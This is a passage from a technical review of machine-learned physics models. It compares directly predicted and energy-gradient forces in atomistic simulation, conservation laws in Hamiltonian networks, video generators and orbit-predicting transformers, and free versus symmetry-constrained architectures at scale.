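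Directly predicted stresses cause a similar fault when the simulation box can change size. Bigi and colleagues combined these stresses with gradient forces to separate the effect of the stresses from that of the forces. In a run that should have conserved enthalpy (the energy plus pressure times volume), the box of water expanded rapidly. A thermostat stopped the expansion, but the box settled at the wrong size.

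The drift can also depend on the size of the system. Eissler, Korjakow and colleagues (2025), in *How simple can you go?*, trained a transformer called MD-ET on about 30 million molecular structures. The model has no built-in rotation symmetry and doesn't compute forces as the gradient of an energy. In constant-energy runs, it roughly conserved energy for a range of small structures, but the energy diverged for larger ones. Eissler and colleagues removed the net force and torque from every prediction, so errors in those two quantities can't be the cause.

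One explanation is that a weak swirl mainly heats vibrations with nearly equal frequencies, as in the spring example. A small molecule has few vibrations, with wide gaps between their frequencies. A larger one has many more in much the same frequency range, so more pairs are close enough to gain energy. Another possible explanation is that larger structures differ more from the network's training data. Testing structures of different sizes but similar force errors would help separate the two explanations.

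Conserving energy doesn't guarantee a sensible simulation, though. Hänseroth and Dreßler fine-tuned MACE-MP-0, which has gradient forces and exact rotation symmetry, on a layered crystal of molybdenum and sulphur. The version with the lowest force error on held-out structures failed on a pure sulphur crystal. Despite a thermostat, the crystal heated to nearly 2,000 K within 100 steps, and the simulation broke down at step 140. Fine-tuning had damaged the energy surface for structures outside the narrow training set, and computing forces as the gradient of that surface doesn't correct its errors.

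### Why a thermostat doesn't repair the damage

Most simulations run at constant temperature, with a thermostat that might remove the extra heat. Bigi and colleagues tried several thermostats on the same water, with a target of 300 K.

A Langevin thermostat acts locally, applying friction and random kicks to each atom separately. Its response time τ sets how quickly it corrects deviations from the target temperature. A global thermostat instead multiplies all velocities by the same factor, which disturbs the motion much less.

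| Thermostat | τ | Excess temperature, direct PET | Excess temperature, ORB-v2 | Side effect with direct PET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 1,000 fs | 12.8 K | 51.0 K | slightly faster diffusion |
| Local | 100 fs | 1.4 K | 4.2 K | diffusion about 1.5 times slower |
| Local | 10 fs | 0.1 K | 0.4 K | diffusion about 5 times slower |
| Global | 10 fs | 0.3 K | 1.0 K | hydrogen and oxygen at different temperatures |

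With a weak local thermostat, the water settles at the temperature where the thermostat removes heat as fast as the forces add it. The excess temperature should therefore be roughly the heating rate multiplied by τ. For τ = 1 picosecond, that gives about 7 K for PET and 70 K for ORB-v2, which is the right order of magnitude. Dividing τ by ten should divide the excess by about ten, as it does in the table.

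A strong local thermostat gets the temperature right, but its friction slows the atoms' diffusion, so the run can't be used to measure diffusion. It also makes other studies take longer. When diffusion is five times slower, the simulation must run about five times longer to explore the same range of slow rearrangements. Predicting forces directly makes each step only two to three times faster, so the simulation takes more computing time overall.

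The global thermostat avoids the friction and holds the average temperature within 1 K of the target, but the two elements settle at different temperatures. With direct PET, hydrogen settled at 295.6 K and oxygen at 309.9 K. With ORB-v2, hydrogen settled at 336 K and oxygen at 230 K. Water has two hydrogen atoms for each oxygen atom, so these deviations nearly cancel in the average, but they still make the liquid lose some of its structure and diffuse too fast.

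A simple model shows why a stronger global thermostat doesn't help. Suppose a system has two equally large groups of atoms, A and B. The false forces heat them at rates P_A and P_B, and collisions pass heat between them at a rate k(T_A − T_B). The global thermostat removes the same fraction γ of each group's heat per unit time. In a steady state,

P_A = γT_A + k(T_A − T_B) and P_B = γT_B − k(T_A − T_B).

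Adding the equations gives γ = (P_A + P_B)/2T₀, where T₀ is the average temperature. Subtracting them gives

T_A − T_B = (P_A − P_B)/(γ + 2k).

The total heating fixes γ, so the gap depends on the forces and on how quickly the groups exchange heat. A faster thermostat response doesn't close it. For example, if the forces heat A by 10 K per picosecond, leave B alone, and k is 0.1 per picosecond, a perfect global thermostat at 300 K leaves A at 323 K and B at 277 K. If the forces heat A and cool B, the gap is larger still. A single scaling factor can't cool one group while warming the other.

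A local thermostat can close the gap because it pulls each atom towards the target separately, but this also disrupts the motion. Bigi and colleagues tried to avoid this trade-off with a thermostat that acts strongly on fast vibrations and gently on slow motions. It had worked well for errors caused by long time steps, but with direct forces it failed badly, leaving PET's water at 524 K and ORB-v2's at 1,182 K. Gradient models stayed within 5 K of the target. The relative asymmetry is largest in the slow, collective motions, which this thermostat barely damps. Damping them more would slow diffusion again.

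Rescaling the velocities at every step to keep the total energy constant has the same weakness. It stops the runaway, but different elements still settle at different temperatures. In classical physics, every kind of atom in equilibrium should have the same average kinetic energy. The proof assumes a Hamiltonian, so it doesn't apply to forces that a network predicts directly.

### Finding a stable structure is a more forgiving task

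Geometry optimisation moves the atoms until the forces vanish. Many optimisers compare energies along the way, which doesn't work if the forces aren't the slope of that energy. Others use only the forces, and directly predicted forces can in principle lead them round a loop forever.

This needn't happen near a stable structure. In the spring example, a particle that moves in the direction of the force spirals inwards, and its distance from the centre shrinks at a rate that depends on the spring's stiffness but not on the strength of the swirl. *The dark side of the forces* reports similar behaviour in water. With FIRE, an optimiser that works like a simulation with friction, direct and gradient PET reached similar structures. L-BFGS, which usually converges faster, estimates the system's stiffness from earlier steps and assumes that this stiffness is symmetric. With ORB-v2, L-BFGS reached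 much the same structure as FIRE, but the remaining force fluctuated so much that it was hard to decide when to stop.

The table shows how often L-BFGS met a strict convergence limit within 1,000 steps.

| Model | Forces | Single water molecule | Liquid water | Crystals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PET | gradient | 83% | 58% | not tested |
| PET | direct | 75% | 52% | not tested |
| MACE-MP-0 | gradient | 94% | 83% | 99% |
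| SevenNet | gradient | 81% | 88% | 97% |
| ORB-v2 | direct | 69% | 9% | 76% |

The difference is small in the PET rows, which give the fairest comparison. Bigi and colleagues concluded in 2026 that accurate direct-force models have almost no qualitative drawbacks for optimisation, because an accurate model must be nearly conservative.

A much larger test partly supports them. Loew, Sun and colleagues used seven models to relax about 10,000 semiconductors and compute their phonons in *Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials are Ready for Phonons* (2024). The table includes the three best gradient models and the two direct models, ORB and a version of EquiformerV2.

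| Model | Forces | Failed relaxations | Volume error (Å³ per atom) | Error in highest frequency (K) | Stable crystals called unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MatterSim | gradient | 0.10% | 0.244 | 17 | 5% |
| SevenNet | gradient | 0.15% | 0.283 | 40 | 19% |
| MACE-MP-0 | gradient | 0.14% | 0.392 | 61 | 5% |
| ORB | direct | 0.82% | 0.082 | 291 | 85% |
| EquiformerV2 | direct | 0.85% | 0.084 | 780 | 93% |

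(Frequencies are given as equivalent temperatures. Most crystals in the set have a highest frequency between 500 and 2,000 K.)

The two direct models failed more often, but still in fewer than 1% of cases, and their relaxed volumes were about three times as accurate as the next best model's. Loew and colleagues credit this accuracy partly to the models' very large training set, so it doesn't show that direct forces are better for optimisation. The same two models were by far the worst at predicting phonons.

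### Phonons depend on small differences between forces

A phonon program shifts an atom slightly and records how the forces change. A ripple of 2 meV/Å in the predicted forces would move the minimum by only 0.002 Å in a direction with a stiffness of 1 eV/Å², so the relaxed structure would still be accurate. But if the program shifts the atom by 0.01 Å each way, the same ripple can change the measured stiffness by 0.2 eV/Å². If the true stiffness is smaller than that, the result can be negative, which makes a stable crystal look unstable.

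A gradient model, whose forces are conservative, also has this kind of error if its energy surface is rough. Direct forces may therefore not always produce bad phonons. Anam, Aghoghovbia and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Assessment and Benchmark Study of Large Atomistic Foundation Models*, compared models on 2,429 crystals and found that a fine-tuned EquiformerV2 gave the best phonon properties and thermal conductivities. Loew and colleagues concluded nearly the opposite about the same architecture. Differences in training or in the size of the shifts might explain the disagreement. In the example, increasing the shift from 0.01 to 0.03 Å cuts the stiffness error to a third, and Bigi and colleagues found that larger shifts made direct PET's phonon calculations more stable.

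Averaged over orientations, PET with direct forces predicts thermal conductivity about as well as a recent SevenNet with gradient forces, but much less well than PET with gradient forces. For titanium, the phonon curves from PET's direct forces also differed significantly from those from its gradient forces, even after the program had made the Jacobian symmetric. The researchers still recommend gradient forces for phonons.

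### Do newer direct-force models do better?

The large 2026 PET model is a demanding test of the claim that accurate direct models optimise well. Structures relaxed with its direct forces deviated from DFT by 0.099, against 0.070 with its gradient forces. Averaging over orientations reduced these deviations to 0.072 and 0.060, so the broken rotation symmetry caused much of the gap but not all of it. The claim still holds for screening large numbers of crystals, since the direct model correctly classified 97.6% of crystals as stable or unstable, almost the same as the gradient model's 97.7%.

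The model does less well when a small distortion matters. To compute how strongly a crystal resists shear, a program relaxes the crystal and then measures its response to strain. In tests of slightly earlier versions of the model, Bigi and colleagues found an average error of 23.0 GPa with direct forces and 8.7 GPa with gradient forces. They attribute the larger error to the lack of energy conservation, but neither version averaged over orientations, so the rotation error probably contributes as well.

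Hänseroth and Dreßler checked the stiffness that other recent models predict at each model's own relaxed structures. Sliding or turning a whole cluster of atoms should meet no resistance, and a true minimum should have no unstable vibrations. An exact formula scores 0.999 on this test, and the best network scores 0.86.

| Model | Direct | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| ORB-v3 | 0.26 | 0.56 |
| eSEN (small) | 0.04 | 0.29 |
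| EquiformerV3 | 0.23 | 0.77 |
| AllScAIP | 0.17 | 0.11 |

Direct-force ORB-v3 clearly improves on ORB-v2, which scores 0.006, and direct-force EquiformerV3 clearly improves on the two EquiformerV2 models, which score 0.04 and 0.01. Gradient forces still do better in three of the four pairs, all except AllScAIP, which scores poorly with either method. The larger PET model, which has gradient forces but learns rotation symmetry from data, scores 0.61. This is the median of all 64 models, so learning the symmetry doesn't obviously handicap it here.

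The same researchers tested whether each vibration of a cluster holds its proper share of heat at constant temperature. The small eSEN model scored 0.38 with direct forces and 0.72 with gradient forces. Direct ORB-v3 scored 0.85, close to the exact formula's 0.90. The exact formula scored below 1 because the runs are short. But this test uses a local thermostat, which suppresses the effects of false heating. Without one, the energy of direct ORB-v3 models still drifts steadily, according to studies that Hänseroth and Dreßler cite.

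## Conservation laws in networks that predict motion directly

The potentials in the previous sections predict forces, and a separate program uses Newton's law to move the atoms. Other networks predict the motion itself. They take the current state of a system, or its recent history, and return the next state. That prediction is used as input for the following step, so small errors can build up over many steps.

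Consider a mass on a frictionless spring. If we plot its velocity against its position in suitable units, the state moves around a circle, and the energy is proportional to the radius squared. Suppose a network rotates the state by the correct angle at every step but also increases the radius by 0.01%. The squared error at each step is only one part in 10⁸ of the variance, but after 10,000 steps the radius has grown by a factor of 1.0001^10,000 ≈ 2.72, and the energy by a factor of about 7.4. If the change in radius were random, with +0.01% and −0.01% equally likely, most of it would cancel and the energy would typically be off by only 2%.

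Another network might keep the radius exactly right but turn the state 0.0001 radians too far at each step. Its one-step error is the same size. After 10,000 steps, the predicted energy is still correct, but the predicted mass is one radian (57°) ahead of its true place in the cycle.

These examples separate three claims about a network: that it predicts accurately, that its predictions conserve some quantity, and that it has learned the right law. The network that stretches the radius predicts single steps accurately but doesn't conserve energy. The network that turns too far conserves energy exactly, but its predictions match a slightly stiffer spring than the real one.

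### Learning an energy function instead of the motion

Greydanus, Dzamba and Yosinski (2019), in *Hamiltonian Neural Networks*, introduced a network that conserves a quantity by construction. Its output is a single number H, computed from the positions q and momenta p. Hamilton's equations then give the motion:

dq/dt = ∂H/∂p and dp/dt = −∂H/∂q.

For a mass m on a spring of stiffness k, the true H is p²/2m + kq²/2, and the equations give the familiar velocity p/m and force −kq. Training adjusts the weights until the slopes of the network's H match the observed rates of change, so it needs no energy labels. By the chain rule,

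dH/dt = (∂H/∂q)(∂H/∂p) − (∂H/∂p)(∂H/∂q) = 0.

This holds for any weights, even random ones. But the conserved quantity is the learned H, which matches the true energy only as well as the network has learned it. Gradient forces for atoms are the special case where the kinetic energy is known and the network learns only the potential energy.

Greydanus and colleagues compared this design with a free network of the same size that predicts the rates of change directly. The test loss measures the error in those rates. The energy error is the mean squared difference between the true energy and the energy along a simulated path.

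| System (all values × 10⁻³) | Test loss: free | Test loss: Hamiltonian | Energy error: free | Energy error: Hamiltonian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass on a spring | 37 | 36 | 170 | 0.38 |
| Ideal pendulum | 35 | 36 | 42 | 25 |
| Real pendulum | 2.2 | 6.0 | 390 | 14 |
| Pendulum seen in images | 17 | 18 | 9.3 | 0.15 |

For the spring, the two networks have the same test loss, but the Hamiltonian network's energy error is about 450 times smaller. Its advantage is much smaller for the ideal pendulum. The real pendulum loses a little energy to friction, which a Hamiltonian network can't represent. The Hamiltonian network therefore fits the rates of change worse than the free network does, and it holds the energy roughly constant when it should fall.

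Conserving energy also doesn't guarantee that a network predicts motion accurately. With three bodies attracting one another, both networks performed poorly and their test losses were indistinguishable, although the Hamiltonian network's energy error was about 2,600 times smaller.

### Which ingredient of a Hamiltonian network helps

A Hamiltonian network differs from an unconstrained one in several ways, which Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022) tested separately in *Deconstructing the Inductive Biases of Hamiltonian Neural Networks*. Their main systems were chains of pendulums, either joined by rigid links and described by angles or joined by springs and described by ordinary coordinates. The test runs were 20 times as long as the training runs.

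The Hamiltonian networks usually predicted the motion better. But among runs with similar errors in the predicted states, they violated the true energy about as much as the free networks did. The reason is that training matches the slopes of H, and small errors in slope can add up to a large error in H along a path. If the predicted rates of change are always within δ of the true ones, and G is the steepest slope of the true energy, the energy error after time T is at most TδG. This limit applies to both kinds of network, and in the experiments both energy errors did grow roughly in proportion to time. (The limit assumes that the states stay in a bounded region. The stretched oscillator leaves any such region, and its error grows with its radius, so its energy rises exponentially.)

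This comparison is weaker evidence against conservation than it seems, because matching runs by state error partly matches them by energy error. Energy drift itself moves the predicted states off the true path.

In a second experiment that avoids this problem, Gruver and colleagues trained free networks with a penalty on the asymmetry of a certain matrix of derivatives. Motion follows from some Hamiltonian exactly when this matrix is symmetric, much as forces are conservative exactly when their Jacobian is symmetric. Even at the best penalty strength, accuracy on long test runs hardly improved, and in some cases the networks with the least asymmetry had the largest errors.

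*Second-order structure* did help. A plain free network has to learn how both positions and velocities change. But the rate of change of position is the velocity, so a designer can build that half of the equations into the model and let the network predict only the acceleration. This requires no energy function and works equally well with friction.

| System | Result for the free network with second-order structure |
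|---|---|
| Spring pendulums | matches or beats the Hamiltonian network |
| Rigid pendulums, in angles | much better than a plain free network, but still behind the Hamiltonian one |
| Pendulums with drag | nearly matches a Hamiltonian network with an added friction term; the ordinary Hamiltonian network fits poorly |
| Simulated walking robots | clearly best; the Hamiltonian network is worse than even a plain free network |
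| Magnetic pendulum and rotor | slightly worse than a plain free network |

Gruver and colleagues attribute the gap for rigid pendulums to the complexity of the formulas. When written using angles, the acceleration has many more terms than the energy, so the energy is easier to learn. The benefit in that case comes from the simpler target, and conservation is a by-product.

Atomistic simulations still need conservation. Molecular dynamics already has second-order structure, because the program computes velocities from forces and positions from velocities, yet directly predicted forces heat the water. These simulations also run for far more steps than the pendulum tests, so a steady drift has more time to show.

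### Video generators outside their trained range of speeds

Hamiltonian networks are small and usually receive positions and momenta as input, whereas a video generator receives only pixels and has no built-in equation of motion. *How Far is Video Generation from World Model* (Kang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) tested what such a network learns about mechanics. The study trained diffusion models, which turn noise into video step by step, on simulated scenes of coloured balls. In each scene, a ball moved at constant speed, two balls collided without losing energy, or a ball flew sideways while falling under gravity. The network received the first three frames, which are enough to determine the speeds, and generated the remaining 29. A program then measured each ball's velocity in the generated frames.

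Within the trained range of speeds and sizes, the results were nearly perfect. For constant-speed motion, the largest model in the full comparison (310 million weights, 3 million videos) had an average velocity error of 0.012, close to the 0.010 that the measuring program produces on true videos. Outside the trained range, the model's error was 0.427.

More data and larger models didn't close this gap. As the training set of a medium-sized model grew from 30,000 to 300,000 and then 3 million videos, its error outside the range fell from 0.433 to 0.328, then rose to 0.358. A larger model, with 456 million weights, did no better.

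When Kang and colleagues trained a network only on slow balls (speeds of 1.0 to 1.25) and fast ones (3.75 to 4.0), balls that started at a speed in between tended to slow down or speed up to match one of the two groups, so their momentum changed even though no force acted on them. When the gap in the training speeds was narrower, the network predicted motion correctly at most of the missing speeds. In collisions, errors stayed small for missing combinations of speeds that were surrounded by trained ones, and became large beyond the outermost trained combinations.

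Kang and colleagues describe this as copying the closest training example. In one test, they trained the network only on balls with speeds from 2.5 to 4.0, and added mirrored videos so that balls moved both left and right. When tested on slower balls, the network predicted that some would reverse direction right after the third frame. It had not learned from the mirrored videos that a moving ball keeps its direction.

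Speed is harder to cover with examples than orientation, because it has no upper limit. But the network could handle some unfamiliar cases, such as new combinations of objects. In a more complex simulator, each video contained four of eight types of object. Human judges found 67% of videos of new combinations physically abnormal when the network had trained on 6 combinations, and 10% when it had trained on 60.

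The velocity errors don't show whether a wrongly predicted collision still conserved total momentum or energy. If a generator always conserved both but gave every ball the wrong initial speed, Kang and colleagues' measure would correctly count its predictions as wrong, but it would not show that they obeyed both conservation laws.

### Building in how positions change

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning How the World Evolves*, used this simulator again with a network that has something like second-order structure. The network reduces each frame to coordinates that give the centres and widths of patterns in the image. It computes velocities and accelerations from the first three frames by subtraction. The trained part predicts only how the acceleration changes, and fixed arithmetic then updates the acceleration, velocity and position in turn.

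They trained on speeds from 1 to 4 and tested on speeds from 0.05 to 6, and also varied the sizes of the balls. The table gives the average position error over five tasks, each with its own network.

| Network | Inside the trained range | Outside |
|---|---|---|
| Video diffusion model | 0.069 | 0.369 |
| New design | 0.044 | 0.057 |
| New design without the fixed arithmetic | 0.104 | 0.273 |
| New design with ordinary image features instead of coordinates | 0.062 | 0.151 |

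Outside the range, the diffusion model's error increases about 24 times as much as the new design's. This factor falls to five when one network handles all five tasks and the images have half the width and height. Li and colleagues report only one training run per network, on very simple scenes.

For a ball at constant speed, the correct change in acceleration is zero, so the fixed arithmetic supplies the law of inertia almost by itself. This explains why the design handles new speeds so well, but it also means the network didn't discover inertia from the videos. Nothing in the design conserves momentum or energy, and in one of the tasks a ball loses energy at each bounce. As with the pendulums, the improvement came from building in how positions follow from velocities and accelerations.

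### Checking conservation in realistic videos and in fluids

Large commercial video generators train on real footage, and the researchers who test them usually can't control its contents. For *Evaluating Newtonian Mechanics in Video Generative Models with Real Physical Systems*, Tragoudaras, Zhang and colleagues (2025) filmed about 130 experiments with falling, sliding, swinging and colliding objects. They gave the opening frames to generators such as Veo 3, Kling, Wan 2.1 and Cosmos, then tracked the objects in the generated videos.

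They score conservation and the law of motion separately. One score measures how well the tracked path fits the equation of motion for that experiment. The other measures how much a quantity that should stay constant, such as the total energy, varies over the video. They discard videos in which objects vanish or multiply, and also those with too little movement, because a motionless object would conserve its energy perfectly. The generated videos consistently failed to match real physical dynamics, even when they looked good.

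Comparing two objects in the same scene can reveal errors that aren't visible in one object's path alone. In an example from *Principia* (2026), balls roll down from different heights and hit blocks, but the ball from the greater height doesn't push its block further. In a video from a separate test, of inertia, a rolling solid cylinder correctly arrives before a hollow one.

A network that generates poor videos may still contain information about physics. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) describes a way to run a diffusion model backwards from a real video to recover the model's approximate internal states. These states contain a signal of whether a video is physically plausible, even in models whose own videos break the same physical laws. But the network may not use this information when it generates videos.

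Tests of fluids in generated videos can be very coarse. *WorldModelBench* (2025) gives each video a pass or fail on whether liquid flows naturally and on whether mass is conserved, which it judges by whether objects deform irregularly. A video that slowly loses fluid would pass both tests. If a network that predicts the density in each cell of a grid loses 0.01% of the fluid at every step, 63% is gone after 10,000 steps, though no single frame looks wrong. Adding up the density over all the cells would reveal the loss. A network that instead predicts the flow across each wall between cells can still get the flow wrong, but it can't lose any fluid inside the grid, because whatever leaves one cell enters its neighbour.

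### Accurate orbits without Newton's force law

Planetary orbits offer a cleaner test of whether a model that predicts well has learned the right law. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems. It received the planets' positions as a sequence of tokens and learned to predict the next ones. On new solar systems, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. Even 100 steps ahead, its squared error was about 1,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that the planets don't move.

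The researchers then trained the network further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, which by Newton's law is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun and r is the distance between them. If the network had been using this law to predict orbits, a few examples should have been enough for it to learn to predict the forces. But after training on 1% of the forces in our solar system, it predicted the rest poorly.

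For a larger set of solar systems, Vafa and colleagues used symbolic regression, a search for a simple formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the law implied by the network's force predictions. Five samples gave five different formulas, such as cos(cos(2.19m₁)), and three of them didn't contain the distance. As a control, they applied the same procedure to a simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities, and recovered Newton's law every time.

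The control had an advantage, because a small planet's mass has almost no effect on its orbit. The transformer was given only positions, so it couldn't infer m₁, which the force formula requires. Two other results suggest this isn't the main problem. In the test on our own solar system, the researchers scaled the forces in each sequence to a maximum of 1, which removes the masses, and the network still did poorly. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose motion does reveal the masses. The implied force was proportional to m₁/e^r, which is still wrong.

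Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network relies on different rules of thumb for different tasks. They didn't test whether its predicted orbits conserve energy. Their conclusion doesn't settle this, because a network could conserve energy almost exactly by continuing each orbit along a fixed ellipse, without computing any force.

### Why the same kind of network can learn ellipses or forces

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the failure to how the network receives positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each with its own token. At the start of training, the network represented neighbouring bins no more similarly than distant ones. After training, the best linear readout of a coordinate from its token still had an R² of only 0.86, which makes it hard to compute a distance, let alone a force.

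Continuous coordinates avoid this problem but let the errors from each step accumulate. When Liu and colleagues trained a transformer on them, its simulated planets often fell into the sun or flew off to infinity. Adding random noise to the input positions during training made the predictions much more stable, because the network learned to handle slightly wrong inputs like the ones it produces. With the right amount of noise, continuous coordinates gave better orbits than tokens.

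Noise can also introduce a false law. Suppose a linear network predicts the next state of the oscillator from the current one alone. If the position and velocity each have a variance of 1 and the training noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, the predictor with the lowest squared error shrinks the state by a factor of 1.01 at each step. After 100 steps, 14% of the energy is left. A longer history reduces this bias because the network can average out the noise.

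Liu and colleagues then varied how many past positions the transformer could use and checked how well a linear readout could recover two sets of quantities from its hidden features.

| Past positions available | Force (R²) | Shape and direction of the ellipse (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

They call the network with two positions Newtonian and the one with 100 Keplerian, after Johannes Kepler, who described orbits as ellipses before Newton explained them. The Keplerian network predicted orbits more accurately. Its hidden features also encode conserved quantities more clearly, since they encode the length of the ellipse, which determines a planet's energy per unit mass. The Newtonian network, however, encodes the force more clearly.

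The Newtonian result is less surprising given that the network predicts from two positions. The next position is roughly the straight-line continuation of the last two, plus a correction proportional to the force, so a network that predicts well has little else to compute. The task was also easier than the original one, because every planet orbited the same sun and the time step never changed.

A linear readout shows that the force is present in the hidden features, but Vafa and colleagues tested whether a network would use the force law on a new task. To see whether the two-position network also passes their test, one could train it on many different suns and then give it a few force labels for suns it had never seen.

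## Comparing free and constrained models on equal terms

Some designers build a symmetry into their models and others leave it out, and both groups expect more accuracy for the same effort. Which group is right depends on what the comparison holds equal. In this section, a "constrained" model has rotation symmetry built in and a "free" model does not, unless the text names another law.

### The winner depends on the yardstick

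Kreiman and colleagues compared their largest transformer, which learned rotation symmetry from augmented data, with a small version of eSEN, which has that symmetry built in. Both networks predict forces directly and were trained on the same 4 million molecules from OMol25. The errors are for molecules whose compositions do not occur in the training set.

| | Transformer (free) | eSEN (constrained) |
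|---|---|---|
| Weights | 1 billion | 6 million |
| Training operations | 8.5 × 10¹⁹ | about 10²⁰ |
| Training speed (atoms per second) | 42,000 | 32,000 |
| Time to evaluate 100 atoms | 17 ms | 26 ms |
| Energy error | 118 meV | 130 meV |
| Force error | 18.4 meV/Å | 13.0 meV/Å |

The number of weights is a poor measure of a network's computation, because networks like eSEN reuse the same weight for every pair of neighbouring atoms. The transformer has about 170 times as many weights as eSEN, so a comparison at equal size would strongly favour eSEN. When both are trained with the same number of operations (single additions or multiplications), the transformer's energy error is 9% lower than eSEN's, but its force error is 41% higher. The transformer is also faster, because computer chips and software suit its operations well.

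The match is loose, since Kreiman and colleagues give eSEN's operations only to the nearest power of ten and used a different program to count them. They also warn that every measure is misleading in some way. Two operations can take different amounts of time, and running time changes with the hardware and the software. When Abbott and colleagues timed several versions of MACE, a library of specialised routines made them 2 to 12 times faster than the standard code. This speedup is larger than most of the speed differences between free and constrained models in this section.

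Judging a whole class of networks by one example is also risky. Lysogorskiy and colleagues show that the amount of computation a single constrained design needs can vary by a factor of more than 100, depending on how many terms the designer keeps. They stress that efficiency is meaningful only at a given accuracy, so a fair test compares whole curves of error against computation.

### Colliding objects at equal training operations

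The most careful comparison, *Does Equivariance Matter at Scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024), uses 400,000 simulated scenes in which 3 to 10 solid objects fall and collide. The network receives the objects' surfaces as triangle meshes at two moments and predicts the position of every corner at a third. The direction of gravity is part of the input and rotates with the scene, so the task has exact rotation symmetry.

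Brehmer and colleagues used their earlier Geometric Algebra Transformer, which guarantees symmetry under rotations, translations and reflections, as the constrained network. The free network was a standard transformer. To keep other differences small, they made both networks ignore the order of the triangles and move each object as a rigid whole. They tuned both by hand.

They then trained networks of many sizes for different lengths of time, with budgets from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ operations, and fitted the loss (the mean squared error of the corner positions) with a formula. For a budget of C operations, the best achievable loss was

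free: L = 1.03 / C^0.268

constrained: L = 0.14 / C^0.236.

The constrained transformer had about half the free network's loss at every budget. According to the fits, the free network's loss was 2.3 times as high at the smallest budget and 1.8 times as high at the largest, but the exponents are too uncertain to show whether the gap is really closing.

The loss falls so slowly that the fits imply the free transformer would need roughly 9 to 20 times as many operations to make up a factor of two. However, Brehmer and colleagues found that two networks with the same operation count could differ by up to a factor of ten in training time, partly because their code for the constrained network runs many small operations that leave the chip idle. Until someone writes faster code for it, much of the constrained network's advantage might therefore disappear when training is measured in hours.

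The best use of extra compute also differs between the two networks. It should go mostly to longer training for the free network and mostly to a larger model for the constrained one. Comparing them at one fixed size or number of steps would therefore put one at a disadvantage, and which one depends on the size chosen.

In a second experiment, Brehmer and colleagues fixed the budget at 10¹⁸ operations and varied the amount of distinct training data by a factor of 100,000. The constrained transformer's lead over a free one without augmentation was much larger when data was scarce. Augmentation closed this gap when training made thousands of passes through the data. When training used each example only once, augmentation made no difference, and the constrained transformer stayed ahead. In this experiment, augmentation made up for a shortage of examples but not of computation.

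### Free networks with hundreds of millions of weights

The networks in that study were small. According to the fits, the best free transformer at the largest budget has only about 1.9 million weights. Researchers have since trained much larger free networks on atoms. Abbott and colleagues cite a 2026 conference paper by Qu and colleagues as evidence that the benefit of built-in physics shrinks or reverses as data and models grow.

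In 2026, Bigi and colleagues trained a PET model with 730 million weights. They compared it with the leading openly available models on Matbench Discovery, a benchmark in which a model relaxes crystals and predicts which are stable. All five models in their table use gradient forces.

| Model | Stability score (F1) | Error in thermal conductivity | Deviation of relaxed structures from DFT |
|---|---|---|---|
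| PET (free) | 0.924 | 0.119 | 0.060 |
| eSEN | 0.925 | 0.170 | 0.061 |
| NequIP | 0.906 | 0.125 | 0.063 |
| MatRIS | 0.921 | 0.218 | 0.060 |
| SevenNet | 0.906 | 0.192 | 0.062 |

The F1 score combines the share of crystals predicted to be stable that really are with the share of stable crystals that the model finds. PET matches the best constrained model on F1 and has the lowest error in thermal conductivity. But PET's results come from averaging its predictions over many rotations, which multiplies the running time. Without averaging, its structural deviation of 0.070 would be the largest in the table, though its conductivity error would be the same.

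PET also needed more passes through the training data than published recipes for constrained models use. Its training took ten passes through OMat24, the largest of its three datasets, with direct forces, five more with gradient forces, and then one through all three datasets combined. Bigi and colleagues attribute the extra passes to having to learn the symmetry. The extra training also helps later, because a network that has already learned rotation adapts quickly to new data. Starting from an early version of this PET model, 30 passes through a much smaller dataset were nearly enough, and the errors were half as large as when training started from random weights, which took 700 passes or more.

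On SPICE, a collection of calculations on small molecules, peptides and water clusters, how PET compared with eSEN depended on model size. Bigi and colleagues report errors for seven groups of molecules. The larger PET model, with 190 million weights, had lower energy errors than the larger eSEN in all seven groups and lower force errors in all but two, water and amino acids surrounded by water. For drug-like molecules from the PubChem database, its force error was 3.5 meV/Å, against 4.2 for eSEN. The smaller PET, with 14 million weights, had higher force errors than the smaller eSEN in six of the seven groups.

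PET trained on SPICE for 300 passes, three times as many as eSEN. Bigi and colleagues have no training times for eSEN, but they estimate from its running speed that both models needed about the same amount of computation. If so, PET processes a structure about three times as fast. They plot speed against error for several system sizes and judge PET an excellent compromise between speed and accuracy, but note that better software could change the comparison in favor of either model.

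### Training hidden features to follow rotations

Augmentation trains a free network only to produce correct outputs. Elhag, Raja and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Inter-Atomic Potentials without Explicit Equivariance*, also train the hidden features. Their method, TransIP, uses an ordinary transformer and a small helper network. The helper takes a molecule's hidden features and a rotation, and predicts the rotated molecule's features. The training loss includes the squared difference between this prediction and the actual features.

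After five passes through the same 4 million OMol25 molecules, TransIP beat the same transformer trained with augmentation alone.

| Weights | Force error with augmentation (meV/Å) | Force error with TransIP (meV/Å) |
|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 180 | 147 |
| 85 million | 368 | 74 |
| 302 million | 485 | 58 |

The table shows that the extra loss speeds up early learning, but not that augmentation stops working in large networks. The augmented networks got worse as they grew, which suggests that their training was too short or unstable. Kreiman and colleagues also relied on augmentation with the same 4 million molecules, and their billion-weight transformer reached 18 meV/Å after 10 passes of pretraining and 60 of further training. TransIP processes each molecule in two orientations per step, so an equal number of passes doesn't mean equal computation.

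Elhag and colleagues then trained TransIP for 80 passes and compared it with constrained models trained on the same molecules. For these runs they gave the transformer the distances between atoms as well as their coordinates, so it had less to learn about rotation.

| Model | Energy error (meV per atom) | Force error (meV/Å) |
|---|---|---|
| TransIP, 302 million weights (free) | 1.60 | 14.7 |
| eSEN small, gradient forces | 1.89 | 11.1 |
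| eSEN small, direct forces | 2.19 | 13.0 |
| eSEN medium, direct forces | 1.32 | 6.8 |
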